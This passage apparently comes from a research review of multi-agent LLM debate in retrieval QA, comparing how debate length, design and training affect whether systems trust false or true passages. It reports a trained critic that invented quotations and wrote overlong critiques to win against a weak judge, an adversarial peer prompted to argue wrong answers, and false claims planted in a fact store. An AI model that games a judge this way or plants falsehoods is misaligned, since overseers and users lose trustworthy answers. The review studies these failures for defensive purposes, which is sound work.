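| 2Wiki | 34.6% → 48.8% | 7.1% → 19.2% |
| HotpotQA | 59.3% → 52.9% | 9.3% → 17.4% |

There seems to be a trade-off here. Debate raised accuracy on all four datasets when the passages lacked the answer, and lowered it somewhat on three of them when the passages contained it. It made the system rely more on memory, as the first round of the judge debate did. But each of the three losses is within sampling error, and the gain on NQ is only two questions. A passage without the answer also differs from a false one, since it may offer nothing plausible to believe. Because the split compares only zero and three rounds of response debate, it can't show whether the later rounds made the system rely more on the passages again.

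The worked example shows how that could happen. The question was whom Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. According to one retrieved document, he marries Laurie Forman, but the proponent misread the documents and answered Nina, a short-term girlfriend. The challenger, working from memory, answered Jackie Burkhart. In round two the proponent cited the document and corrected its answer to Laurie Forman, and the challenger agreed. Both debaters had started with wrong answers and ended with the right one. But the challenger couldn't see the document and had only its opponent's word for the new answer. If the document had been false, the same concession would have led both debaters to give the judge the false answer.

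Withholding the passages from the challenger still appears to help. When Hu and colleagues gave every agent the passages, accuracy fell on all six datasets, though only the drop on 2Wiki, from 28.8% to 22.0%, was clearly larger than chance would explain. Zhou and colleagues also withhold them from the challenger in SR-DCR, their variant of the judge debate.

### Length in debates without a disputed passage

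Outside retrieval, there is little sign that longer debates are better. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three copies of Llama 3 8B discuss yes-or-no questions requiring several steps of reasoning for one to ten rounds before voting. Accuracy declined slightly with more rounds, except for an abrupt jump at round ten that they couldn't reproduce as a benefit of further discussion. Each agent had access to only the last two turns, so even in the longest debates no agent read a long transcript.

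They also asked agents whether they wanted to challenge the group's final answer. On the same yes-or-no questions, agents that saw the discussion challenged the answer 60% less often than agents that saw only the answer. The reduction averaged 10% across four datasets. A transcript can evidently make a conclusion look more settled, which may be partly why a longer debate reassures a judge.

Other tests point in different directions:

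- In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), a debate between Llama-3 and Gemma-2 was most accurate after one exchange, at 79.7%, and four more didn't improve on it. Llama-3's accuracy fell mostly because it got stuck in loops.
- Xu and colleagues saw most of the improvement between rounds one and four in a pilot on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement among the agents rose and levelled off at about the same time.
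- *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites a study in which about 0.5% of discussions ended better than the first draft and 0.8% ended worse. It adds that many researchers stop at three or four rounds, so the effect of longer debates remains poorly known.

Which models take part in a debate may matter more than how long it lasts. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate maths problems over four exchanges. They either used three copies of one model or replaced one copy with a different model, which was honest in some debates and unreliable in others. They prompted the unreliable model to commit to a plausible wrong answer and argue for it without hedging. The table gives the accuracy of the original model's copies, in percent.

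| Original model | Third agent | Alone | 1 exchange | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Another copy | 44.3 | 42.0 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Unreliable gpt-oss-120b | 43.7 | 34.2 | 24.4 | 21.6 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Another copy | 75.8 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 75.9 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
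| GPT-4.1 | Unreliable gpt-oss-120b | 76.5 | 75.3 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama-1b | Another copy | 41.8 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 40.4 | 40.1 |
| Llama-1b | Honest gemma-2b | 42.5 | 46.1 | 44.2 | 43.9 | 43.7 |
| Llama-1b | Unreliable gemma-2b | 42.2 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

With Llama-3.1-70B, nearly all the benefit from the honest peer came in the first exchange, while the unreliable peer did as much damage in the second exchange as in the first. Stopping after one exchange would therefore have kept nearly all the benefit and avoided half the harm. GPT-4.1 resisted the unreliable peer almost completely, finishing within a point of the group of three copies. The honest peer may have helped as much by being more able as by adding variety, since gpt-oss-120b is probably much better at maths than Llama-3.1-70B.

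The unreliable peer resembles a debater defending a perturbed passage. Nilayam and colleagues tried making its case more persuasive, but over 100 problems for each version, an elaborate fabricated derivation did not consistently affect GPT-4.1 more than a wrong answer with no derivation. This is weak evidence against the idea that a debater wins by having more to say, although an agent can check maths for itself.

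The judge's ability also affects how much the extra turns help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind. One copy of the model solved a maths problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker, fixed judge decided whether to reward the solver. They compared three formats: the solution alone, the solution with a critique, and both followed by the solver's rebuttal.

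In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, each extra turn helped, and the rebuttal brought the trained solver's accuracy close to the level reached with the standard judge and a critique alone. They measured the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Greater leniency alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but the correlation doesn't show which type of error became less common.

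A judge that can't work out the answer has to rely on what the debaters write. This fits the large effect of extra rounds in the judge debates, where the judge often didn't know the year in question. But such a judge is easier to fool. The critic facing the weakened judge learned to invent quotations. When critiques had no word limit, critics trained against the standard judge won almost every time by writing long ones.

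*MADRAG* (2026) found the opposite effect in a system for grading essays, where a second round of debate sharply reduced the agreement between the system's marks and the reference marks. In this system, an advocate and a sceptic argue over an essay, and a judge that also has retrieved example essays assigns the mark. When the judge read only the sceptic's case, its marks showed almost no agreement with the reference marks, perhaps because unanswered criticism made it mark too low.

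### What a single score hides

Most of these studies would have missed the trade-off even if it had occurred. If Zhou and colleagues had averaged their results on clean and perturbed questions, GPT-4o's judge debates would have appeared to improve from about 64% after one round to 71% after three, and the average would have hidden that the judge had become easier to mislead.

Kaesberg and colleagues compared groups of agents that voted on an answer with groups that had to reach consensus. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some passages lack the answer, voting scored 56.7 overall and consensus scored 43.6. But voting was better mainly on the answerable questions, and consensus was better on the unanswerable ones, especially when all the agents had to agree. The choice of decision rule thus traded one error for the other. Debate length may have contributed, because consensus took 1.4 rounds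 on average over all their tasks and voting took 3.4, but they didn't split the scores by round.

The ranges in the table below count exchanges or turns after the opening answers, except for *Voting or Consensus?*, where the range counts rounds of discussion before the vote.

| Design | Evidence available | Range tested | Rejecting true evidence, as length increases | Accepting false evidence, as length increases | Overall score, as length increases |
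|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge debate (Zhou and colleagues) | One passage, true or false, against memory | 1, 3 and 5 | Much less often | More often, mainly for subtle errors | Depends on the share of false passages |
| MADAM-RAG | One document per agent, with true and false ones together | 0 to 2 | Slightly more often | Less often | Up on FaithEval |
| DRAG | Passages for one debater, memory for the other | 0 to 3 | Not measured | Not measured | Level or slightly down |
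| *Voting or Consensus?* | No passages in the test of length | 1 to 10 | Not measured | Not measured | Slightly down |
| Mixed models (Nilayam and colleagues) | No passages; peers' answers only | 0 to 4 | Not measured | Not measured | Up with an honest peer, down or level with an unreliable one |
| Debate training (Kenton and colleagues) | No passages; a solution that the judge may be able to check | 0 to 2 | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Up with a weakened judge; no gain from the rebuttal with the standard one |

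## Can a system keep the gain on correct passages without the loss on false ones?

A system largely can, though the evidence is stronger for training the model than for redesigning the debate. Zhou and colleagues propose a modified judge debate called SR-DCR (Self-Reflective Debate for Contextual Reliability). With four of their five models, it scored 12 to 34 points higher than few-shot prompting on perturbed passages and only four or five points lower on clean ones. With Sonnet 3.7, it did slightly worse overall than having the model read the passage and answer, and the experiments don't show which part of the design produces the gains. In tests that scored correct and false claims separately, two training methods did better on both.

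### How SR-DCR decides

SR-DCR starts from the same two answers as the ordinary judge debate, the context answer and the prior answer. It then has three stages:

1. A defender, which sees the passage, argues that it is coherent and helpful. A critic, which sees only the question, supports the prior answer and argues that the passage is misleading or fabricated. After opening statements they debate for six rounds, with the critic speaking first in each. A judge follows the transcript and calls the passage reasonable or unreasonable after every round.
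2. The system scores the model's confidence in its prior answer and labels it high if the score is at least 0.90.
3. If the judge finds the passage reasonable, the system returns the context answer. If not, it returns the prior answer when confidence is high and abstains when confidence is low.

The confidence score is in effect the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the *L* tokens (words or pieces of words) in its prior answer:

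Conf = exp( (1/*L*) Σᵢ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *q*, *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁) )

Anthropic's interface doesn't reveal these probabilities, so for the Claude models, Zhou and colleagues ask the question 16 more times and use the share of replies that match the original answer. At least 15 must match to pass the threshold of 0.90. In every model, more than 88% of the answers above this threshold concerned facts that the model recalled correctly at least 85% of the time, which gives the threshold some support.

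In the Lukhi census example, a passage gives 1966, but the model correctly answers 2006 from memory. The defender argues for 1966, and the critic argues for 2006 without seeing the passage. If the judge finally calls the passage unreasonable, the system answers 2006 when the model's confidence in that answer is 0.95 and gives no answer when it is 0.70. The table adds the other possible outcomes, including those for a clean passage and a model that wrongly answers 1996 from memory.

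| Passage gives | Prior answer | Verdict on the passage | Confidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 2006 | Unreasonable | 0.95 | 2006 (right) |
| 1966 | 2006 | Unreasonable | 0.70 | No answer |
| 1966 | 2006 | Reasonable | 0.95 or 0.70 | 1966 (wrong) |
| 2006 | 1996 | Reasonable | 0.95 or 0.70 | 2006 (right) |
| 2006 | 1996 | Unreasonable | 0.95 | 1996 (wrong) |
| 2006 | 1996 | Unreasonable | 0.70 | No answer |

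### What the rule cannot do

Zhou and colleagues define the final verdict as the earliest one that stays the same until the end of the debate, which always matches the last verdict. For example, if the six verdicts are unreasonable, unreasonable, reasonable, unreasonable, reasonable and reasonable, the verdict stabilises as "reasonable" in round five. The system could give the same answers by reaching a verdict only after the last round. The rule also never shortens a debate, because nobody can know that a verdict has stabilised until the last round is over.

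The confidence score has a similar limitation. It matters only after the judge has rejected the passage, so it can't preserve a correct prior answer when the judge wrongly accepts a false passage. In the third row of the table, the system answers 1966 no matter how sure the model was that the answer was 2006.

The score also can't raise accuracy as Zhou and colleagues measure it, because it only replaces some prior answers with abstentions, and an abstention never matches the true answer. It can still prevent wrong answers, as the last two rows show, which is useful where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. But the paper doesn't report how often the system abstained.

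If the code follows the published rule, any gain in perturbed accuracy must therefore come from the debate. This is slightly uncertain because the paper's conclusion describes the method as deferring to memory when confidence is high, which could also mean that it keeps a confident prior answer regardless of what the judge decides.

### Results on the five models

The table compares SR-DCR with naive debate and few-shot prompting. "Random swapping" is the earlier baseline that mixes in answers from memory at random, and here it is matched to SR-DCR's clean accuracy. SR-DCR is more accurate than naive debate when the share of false passages is above the value in the last column.

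| Model | SR-DCR, clean | SR-DCR, perturbed | Random swapping, perturbed | SR-DCR, overall | Naive debate, overall | Few-shot, overall | Beats naive debate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.7% | 29.7% | 10% | 62.7% | 59.3% | 54.2% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 54.5% | 43% | 74.6% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 95.3% | 49.9% | 19% | 72.6% | 64.2% | 58.0% | 14% |
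| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 91.0% | 47.9% | 44% | 69.8% | 72.7% | 70.9% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 95.0% | 28.4% | 11% to 15% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 54.2% | 38% |

With GPT-4o, SR-DCR came close to combining the strengths of long and short debates. It nearly matched the five-round judge debate's clean accuracy (96.0%) and the one-round debate's perturbed accuracy (57.3%). SR-DCR's debates run for six rounds, more than any of the ordinary judge debates, so length alone doesn't make a judge accept misleading passages.

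The comparison with random swapping suggests that SR-DCR makes better judgements and is not just more cautious. Except with Sonnet, its accuracy on perturbed passages is well above what indiscriminate distrust would achieve for the same loss of accuracy on correct passages. Among the ordinary three-round judge debates, only Llama's passed this test.

Sonnet 3.7 is the exception. SR-DCR beat naive debate by a negligible 0.6 points on perturbed passages but trailed it by 7.0 points on clean ones, about twice the margin of error. Naive debate is therefore the better choice for this model unless nearly all passages are false. Sonnet was the newest of the five models, so its result may be more relevant to current systems than the other four results, but one model can't establish a trend.

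The paper overstates some of these results. It claims that SR-DCR had the best perturbed accuracy on Sonnet, but the one-round judge debate scored higher, at 50.3%. It also reports gains of 10.2 points over the five-round judge debate on GPT-4o and 20.2 points over self-criticism on Haiku, but both figures are the gaps over naive debate.

Nearly all of SR-DCR's advantage over naive debate came from passages with small errors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under naive debate and then under SR-DCR.

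| Model | Offset 20 | Offset 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.3 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 → 47.5 | 71.7 → 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.3 → 55.6 | 46.7 → 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.7 → 33.3 | 71.7 → 68.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.7 → 20.3 | 35.0 → 33.3 |

This pattern is encouraging, since small errors did the most damage in the longer judge debates. It is also surprising, because a small date error gives a critic little to argue against, especially if the critic can't see the passage. The judge was probably responding more to how well the fact matched its own memory than to anything in the passage.

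### Missing test items

Some of the scores can't come from the full test. Each offset has 60 questions, so every score should be a multiple of 1/60, but GPT-4o's 47.46% at offset 20 fits 28 correct answers out of 59, and Haiku's 55.56% fits 30 out of 54. The same arithmetic suggests that the perturbed results leave out at least 19 of the 300 questions for Haiku, 9 for GPT-4o, 8 for Sonnet and 4 for Llama. Sonnet's total supports this, because 140 correct answers out of 292 is 47.945%, which would explain why the paper gives 47.94% in one table and 47.95% in another.

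Abstentions, the most obvious explanation, don't explain the missing items well. None of GPT-3.5's perturbed items are missing, although it could answer only about a third of the questions from memory and should have abstained whenever its judge rejected a passage for one of the others. Another possible explanation is that the scoring program couldn't read some replies.

If all the missing items were errors, perturbed accuracy would fall to 53.0% for GPT-4o and to 46.7% for both Haiku and Sonnet, but the comparison with naive debate would hardly change. Missing items are a bigger concern for Sonnet's clean accuracy. Its score of 91.04% can come from at most 279 of the 300 questions. If Sonnet abstained on the other 21, it answered only 84.7% of all 300 clean questions correctly.

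### Which part of SR-DCR helps?

SR-DCR differs from the ordinary judge debate in several ways. Its critic does not see the passage, whereas the paper is unclear about whether this is also true in the ordinary debate. The critic also attacks the passage itself instead of only defending another answer, and the judge rules on the passage instead of picking a winner. The two judges may also read different material, since Zhou and colleagues give the ordinary judge the question, the passage and the transcript, but mention only the transcript for SR-DCR's judge. A judge without the passage in its prompt might well be less likely to copy from it.

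Zhou and colleagues didn't test any of these changes separately. They put the most emphasis on withholding the passage from the critic. DRAG also withholds passages from one debater, and it did somewhat worse when every agent could read them. But nobody has published the obvious comparison, a version of SR-DCR in which the critic can read the passage.

According to the abstract, SR-DCR beats baselines that use confidence alone, but the results include no such baseline. One would be a serious competitor, judging by how much Wu and colleagues' probability rule improved GPT-4o's accuracy without debate. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* proposes two other methods that don't use debate. In one, a model reasons about its confidence in the passage relative to its own knowledge, and in the other, a fixed rule makes that comparison. *Debate-of-Thoughts* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) moves the deliberation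 inside the model and reports better results than earlier methods on several knowledge-conflict benchmarks.

The comparison matters more because SR-DCR needs about 17 model calls per question, plus 16 samples for a Claude model's confidence score, while few-shot prompting needs one call. Zhou and colleagues note that a fixed threshold may not suit every subject, and suggest learning the threshold from data and training a dedicated judge.

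### Showing debaters the conflicting claims

A system that stores facts often removes contradictions before anyone sees them. If one document dates the Lukhi census to 2006 and a newer one dates it to 1966, the store might keep only the newer claim. Someone could then plant a falsehood just by giving it a recent timestamp.

Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, tested the alternative with a system called DebateGraph. It stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and finds a conflict when the same subject and relation have different objects. One version passes only the top-ranked claim to the debate, while the other passes all the competing claims, with their sources, trust scores and amount of supporting evidence. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b then debate for two rounds, and a judge gives the answer.

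The researchers used records of long conversations and, for each of 122 questions, planted a false claim dated 30 days after the true one. F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.116 with one claim to 0.456 with all of them. The planted claim succeeded on 7 questions, down from 22. Both versions used about the same amount of text.

The drop in successful attacks accounts for only 12% of the questions, so it can't explain most of the rise in F1. On most of the questions that improved, the debaters hadn't adopted the planted answer in the first place. They probably couldn't give the right answer because the store had already discarded it.

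These large effects also depend on a change that Khan and colleagues made after their planned experiment. They had limited retrieval to 40 candidate facts, which left out the planted contradiction in 39 of 51 cases. Under that limit, F1 rose by only 0.084 on the poisoned questions, and successful attacks fell from 5 to 3, which could be chance. Raising the limit to 200 produced the large effects. They report both sets of results, and the change seems reasonable, since debaters can't weigh a contradiction that the system never retrieves.

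Showing all the claims makes no difference when the retrieved facts agree, because the two versions then produce identical prompts. The test provides less evidence about contradictions in which the newer claim is true. Every planted claim was false, newer than its rival and attributed to an outside writer, so debaters who always sided with the older claim would have done very well. That habit would be harmful when a new document corrects an old mistake, which is equivalent to a clean passage contradicting a wrong memory.

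On a second set of 100 questions, based on Wikipedia paragraphs, F1 rose by 0.111 on the 33 where the system retrieved a conflict, but the gain over the full set was within sampling error. Giving the debaters the entire conversation was still the most accurate approach, but it cost about 13 times as much.

Khan and colleagues also tried to filter out false claims before they entered the store, by scoring how well each new claim connected to what the store already contained. The filter initially rejected none of the 122 planted claims, and only 3 after repairs. All the planted answers were names already in the store, compared with 53% of the true answers, so the false claims looked more familiar than many of the true ones. The filter also lowered F1 by 0.075, mostly because it marked true claims as out of date. This kind of filter misses a plausible falsehood for much the same reason that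 a judge misses a small date error.

### Fetching new evidence in each round

A debate over one passage adds no new facts, but the debaters in *Tool-MAD* search again in each round, so they could find a second source for the Lukhi census date.

On four sets of factual claims, Tool-MAD averaged 71.0% accuracy with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 68.0% for a debate system that retrieved its evidence once, before the debate started. With Llama 3.3-70B, the gap was much larger, 74.0% against 56.5%.

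Most of the benefit seems to come from having two kinds of source. Accuracy averaged 71.0% when one debater searched a fixed collection and the other searched the web, but about 63% when both used the same tool. Rewriting the search queries in response to the opponent's last answer added 0 to 2.5 points, depending on the dataset. With 200 claims per dataset, the margin of error is about 6 points, so rewriting the queries may contribute nothing.

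Accuracy on FEVER, one of the four sets, rose until the third round and dipped slightly in the fourth. The debaters retrieve new text as they go, so this curve reflects the effects of both more argument and more evidence.

Tool-MAD also has a check that could backfire on false passages. A debate ends early only if the debaters agree and their answers score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved text supports. An agent that repeated 1966 from a false page would get a perfect faithfulness score, while one that rejected the page and answered 2006 from memory would score badly. The check raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points on ordinary claims, but the tests included no planted false pages, so the check's effect on context bias is unknown.

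### Training a model to resist and to accept

A model trained only to resist false arguments may learn to ignore true ones as well. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) show this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* and propose persuasion-balanced training as a remedy.

They made the training data from debates between two small models over trivia questions. At each turn a model wrote several alternative replies, and the debate branched from each one. A reply *y* earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it:

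*s*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + Σ *s*(*y′*), summed over the direct replies *y′* to *y*

A reply scores higher than its alternatives if it led to more correct answers later. The higher-scoring reply is sometimes a refusal to change position and sometimes a concession. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply, using equal numbers of examples where it was a refusal and where it was a concession. They also trained versions on only one kind of example.

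In half of the test items, the model had given a correct answer and the other agent argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model had given a wrong answer and the other agent argued for the correct one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each half.

| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Accept only | 20.9 | 62.6 |
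| Mistral-7B | Resist only | 64.7 | 22.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 |

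Balanced training greatly improved the two Llama models' resistance and also increased their acceptance of corrections. Mistral gained 28 points on resistance but lost 6 on acceptance, a loss about as large as the variation between its training runs.

A test with only false arguments would have ranked resist-only training first, which would be the wrong choice because the resulting model accepted only one correction in seven. When an adversary argued for falsehoods over several rounds, the untrained Llama-3.1-70B adopted them 60.8% of the time, the balanced version 22.7% and the resist-only version 15.1%.

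The main doubt is whether the method would help with small errors about obscure facts. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with about 96% accuracy whether the balanced Llama-3.1-8B would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the alternative. The model had learned to pick whichever answer it rated more plausible. That works well for trivia, where a model often recognises a right answer that it failed to produce. It helps little with the Lukhi census if the model rates 1966 as plausible as 2006.

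The debates also contained no retrieved passages. No one has yet used such a model as the judge either. This kind of training would matter most there, because the debaters in a judge debate are told not to change their positions.

Huang and colleagues' TRACE deals with retrieved passages and uses debates only to produce training data. For each training question, it records whether the model's memory, the passage or both support the correct answer. Training then makes correct answers more probable and the wrong answers from the debate less probable. The table gives simple averages over three kinds of question in ConFiQA, a benchmark of knowledge conflicts. Knowledgeable-R1 is a rival method that uses reinforcement learning.

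| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, correct passage | Qwen2.5-7B, false passage | Llama-3.1-8B, correct passage | Llama-3.1-8B, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 28.0% | 28.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Passage in the prompt | 68.8% | 10.9% | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.8% | 22.6% | 75.3% | 38.0% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% | 78.0% | 47.0% |
| TRACE | 89.6% | 41.4% | 89.3% | 46.2% |

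Both trained models became much better at using correct passages and at resisting false ones. They did better with a false passage than the untrained models did with none, perhaps partly because many false passages in ConFiQA are only partly false. Trained Qwen's lead over untrained Qwen in this comparison was largest, at about 22 points, on questions where only one step in a chain of evidence was wrong and the other steps could still help.

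The debates account for a small part of the improvement. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with the model's own answers with and without the passage, Qwen's average fell by 3.4 points on correct passages and 2.1 on false ones. Removing the part of the training that discourages unfinished answers, such as "First" for "First Lady of the United States", lowered these averages more, by 4.7 and 3.6 points.

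TRACE did worse when useful and irrelevant passages were mixed together. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several sources, the Llama version scored 31.2%, below both ordinary fine-tuning (33.6%) and Knowledgeable-R1 (37.1%). TRACE's training also left out every question that the model could answer from neither memory nor the passage, so it had no examples of when to abstain.

### Stopping each debate at the right time

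Instead of fixing the number of rounds, a system could decide during each debate whether to continue. If GPT-4o's judge ruled after one round on every false passage and after three on every correct one, it would average 76.7%, compared with 70.8% for three rounds throughout. But such a rule would require already knowing which passages were false, which is what the debate is meant to determine. A practical rule has to rely on something observable, usually agreement among the agents.

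Agreement is an unreliable sign of a correct answer when every agent has read the same false passage. Unanimous answers can be wrong even without planted falsehoods. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), debates that stopped at unanimity lasted an average of 1.4 to 1.8 rounds, counting the opening answers as round one, and their decisions were 67.9% to 94.9% accurate, depending on the subject.

The paper's alternative keeps a set of possible answers, built to include the right one about 95% of the time, and commits only when a single answer remains. This settled fewer questions but got a larger share of them right. Such guarantees generally assume that new questions resemble those used to calibrate the method. A system calibrated on mostly correct passages would lose that guarantee if someone began planting false ones.

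Other stopping rules mainly save computation. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) has a model score how closely the agents agree after each round, and stops the debate when the accumulated scores pass a statistical threshold. The paper states that the rule doesn't improve an answer by itself. *HCP-MAD* (2026) ends a debate between two different models when they agree, and passes the question to a further stage when they keep swapping answers or both refuse to change them. In a judge debate, where both sides are instructed to hold their positions, almost every question would go to the further stage because both sides would refuse to move.

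The system in *SELENE*, by Verma, Gupta and colleagues, instead decides whether to hold a debate at all. It checks for warning signs, such as a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and the probability it gives its answer. This could avoid the risks of a long debate on easy questions, but a model that confidently repeats a false passage might show no such signs.

A trained moderator may do better than a fixed rule. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model both to decide when a debate should stop and to choose the final answer. With the moderator doing both, debates between Llama-3.1-8B models averaged 57.3% across five sets of maths and reasoning questions. When the moderator only decided when to stop, the average was 52.3% with a majority vote choosing the answer and 54.1% with an untrained judge choosing it. When it only chose the answer, after a fixed three rounds, the average was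 51.9%. Better timing seems to help most when the method of choosing the answer also improves.

None of these studies reports separately how stopping affects the use of correct passages and the acceptance of false ones. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compared the general accuracy of full-length debates, two adaptive stopping rules and a cutoff at round three on science and maths questions. The cutoff was about as accurate as the alternatives and used substantially less text. Adaptive stopping helped on some individual tasks but used more text.
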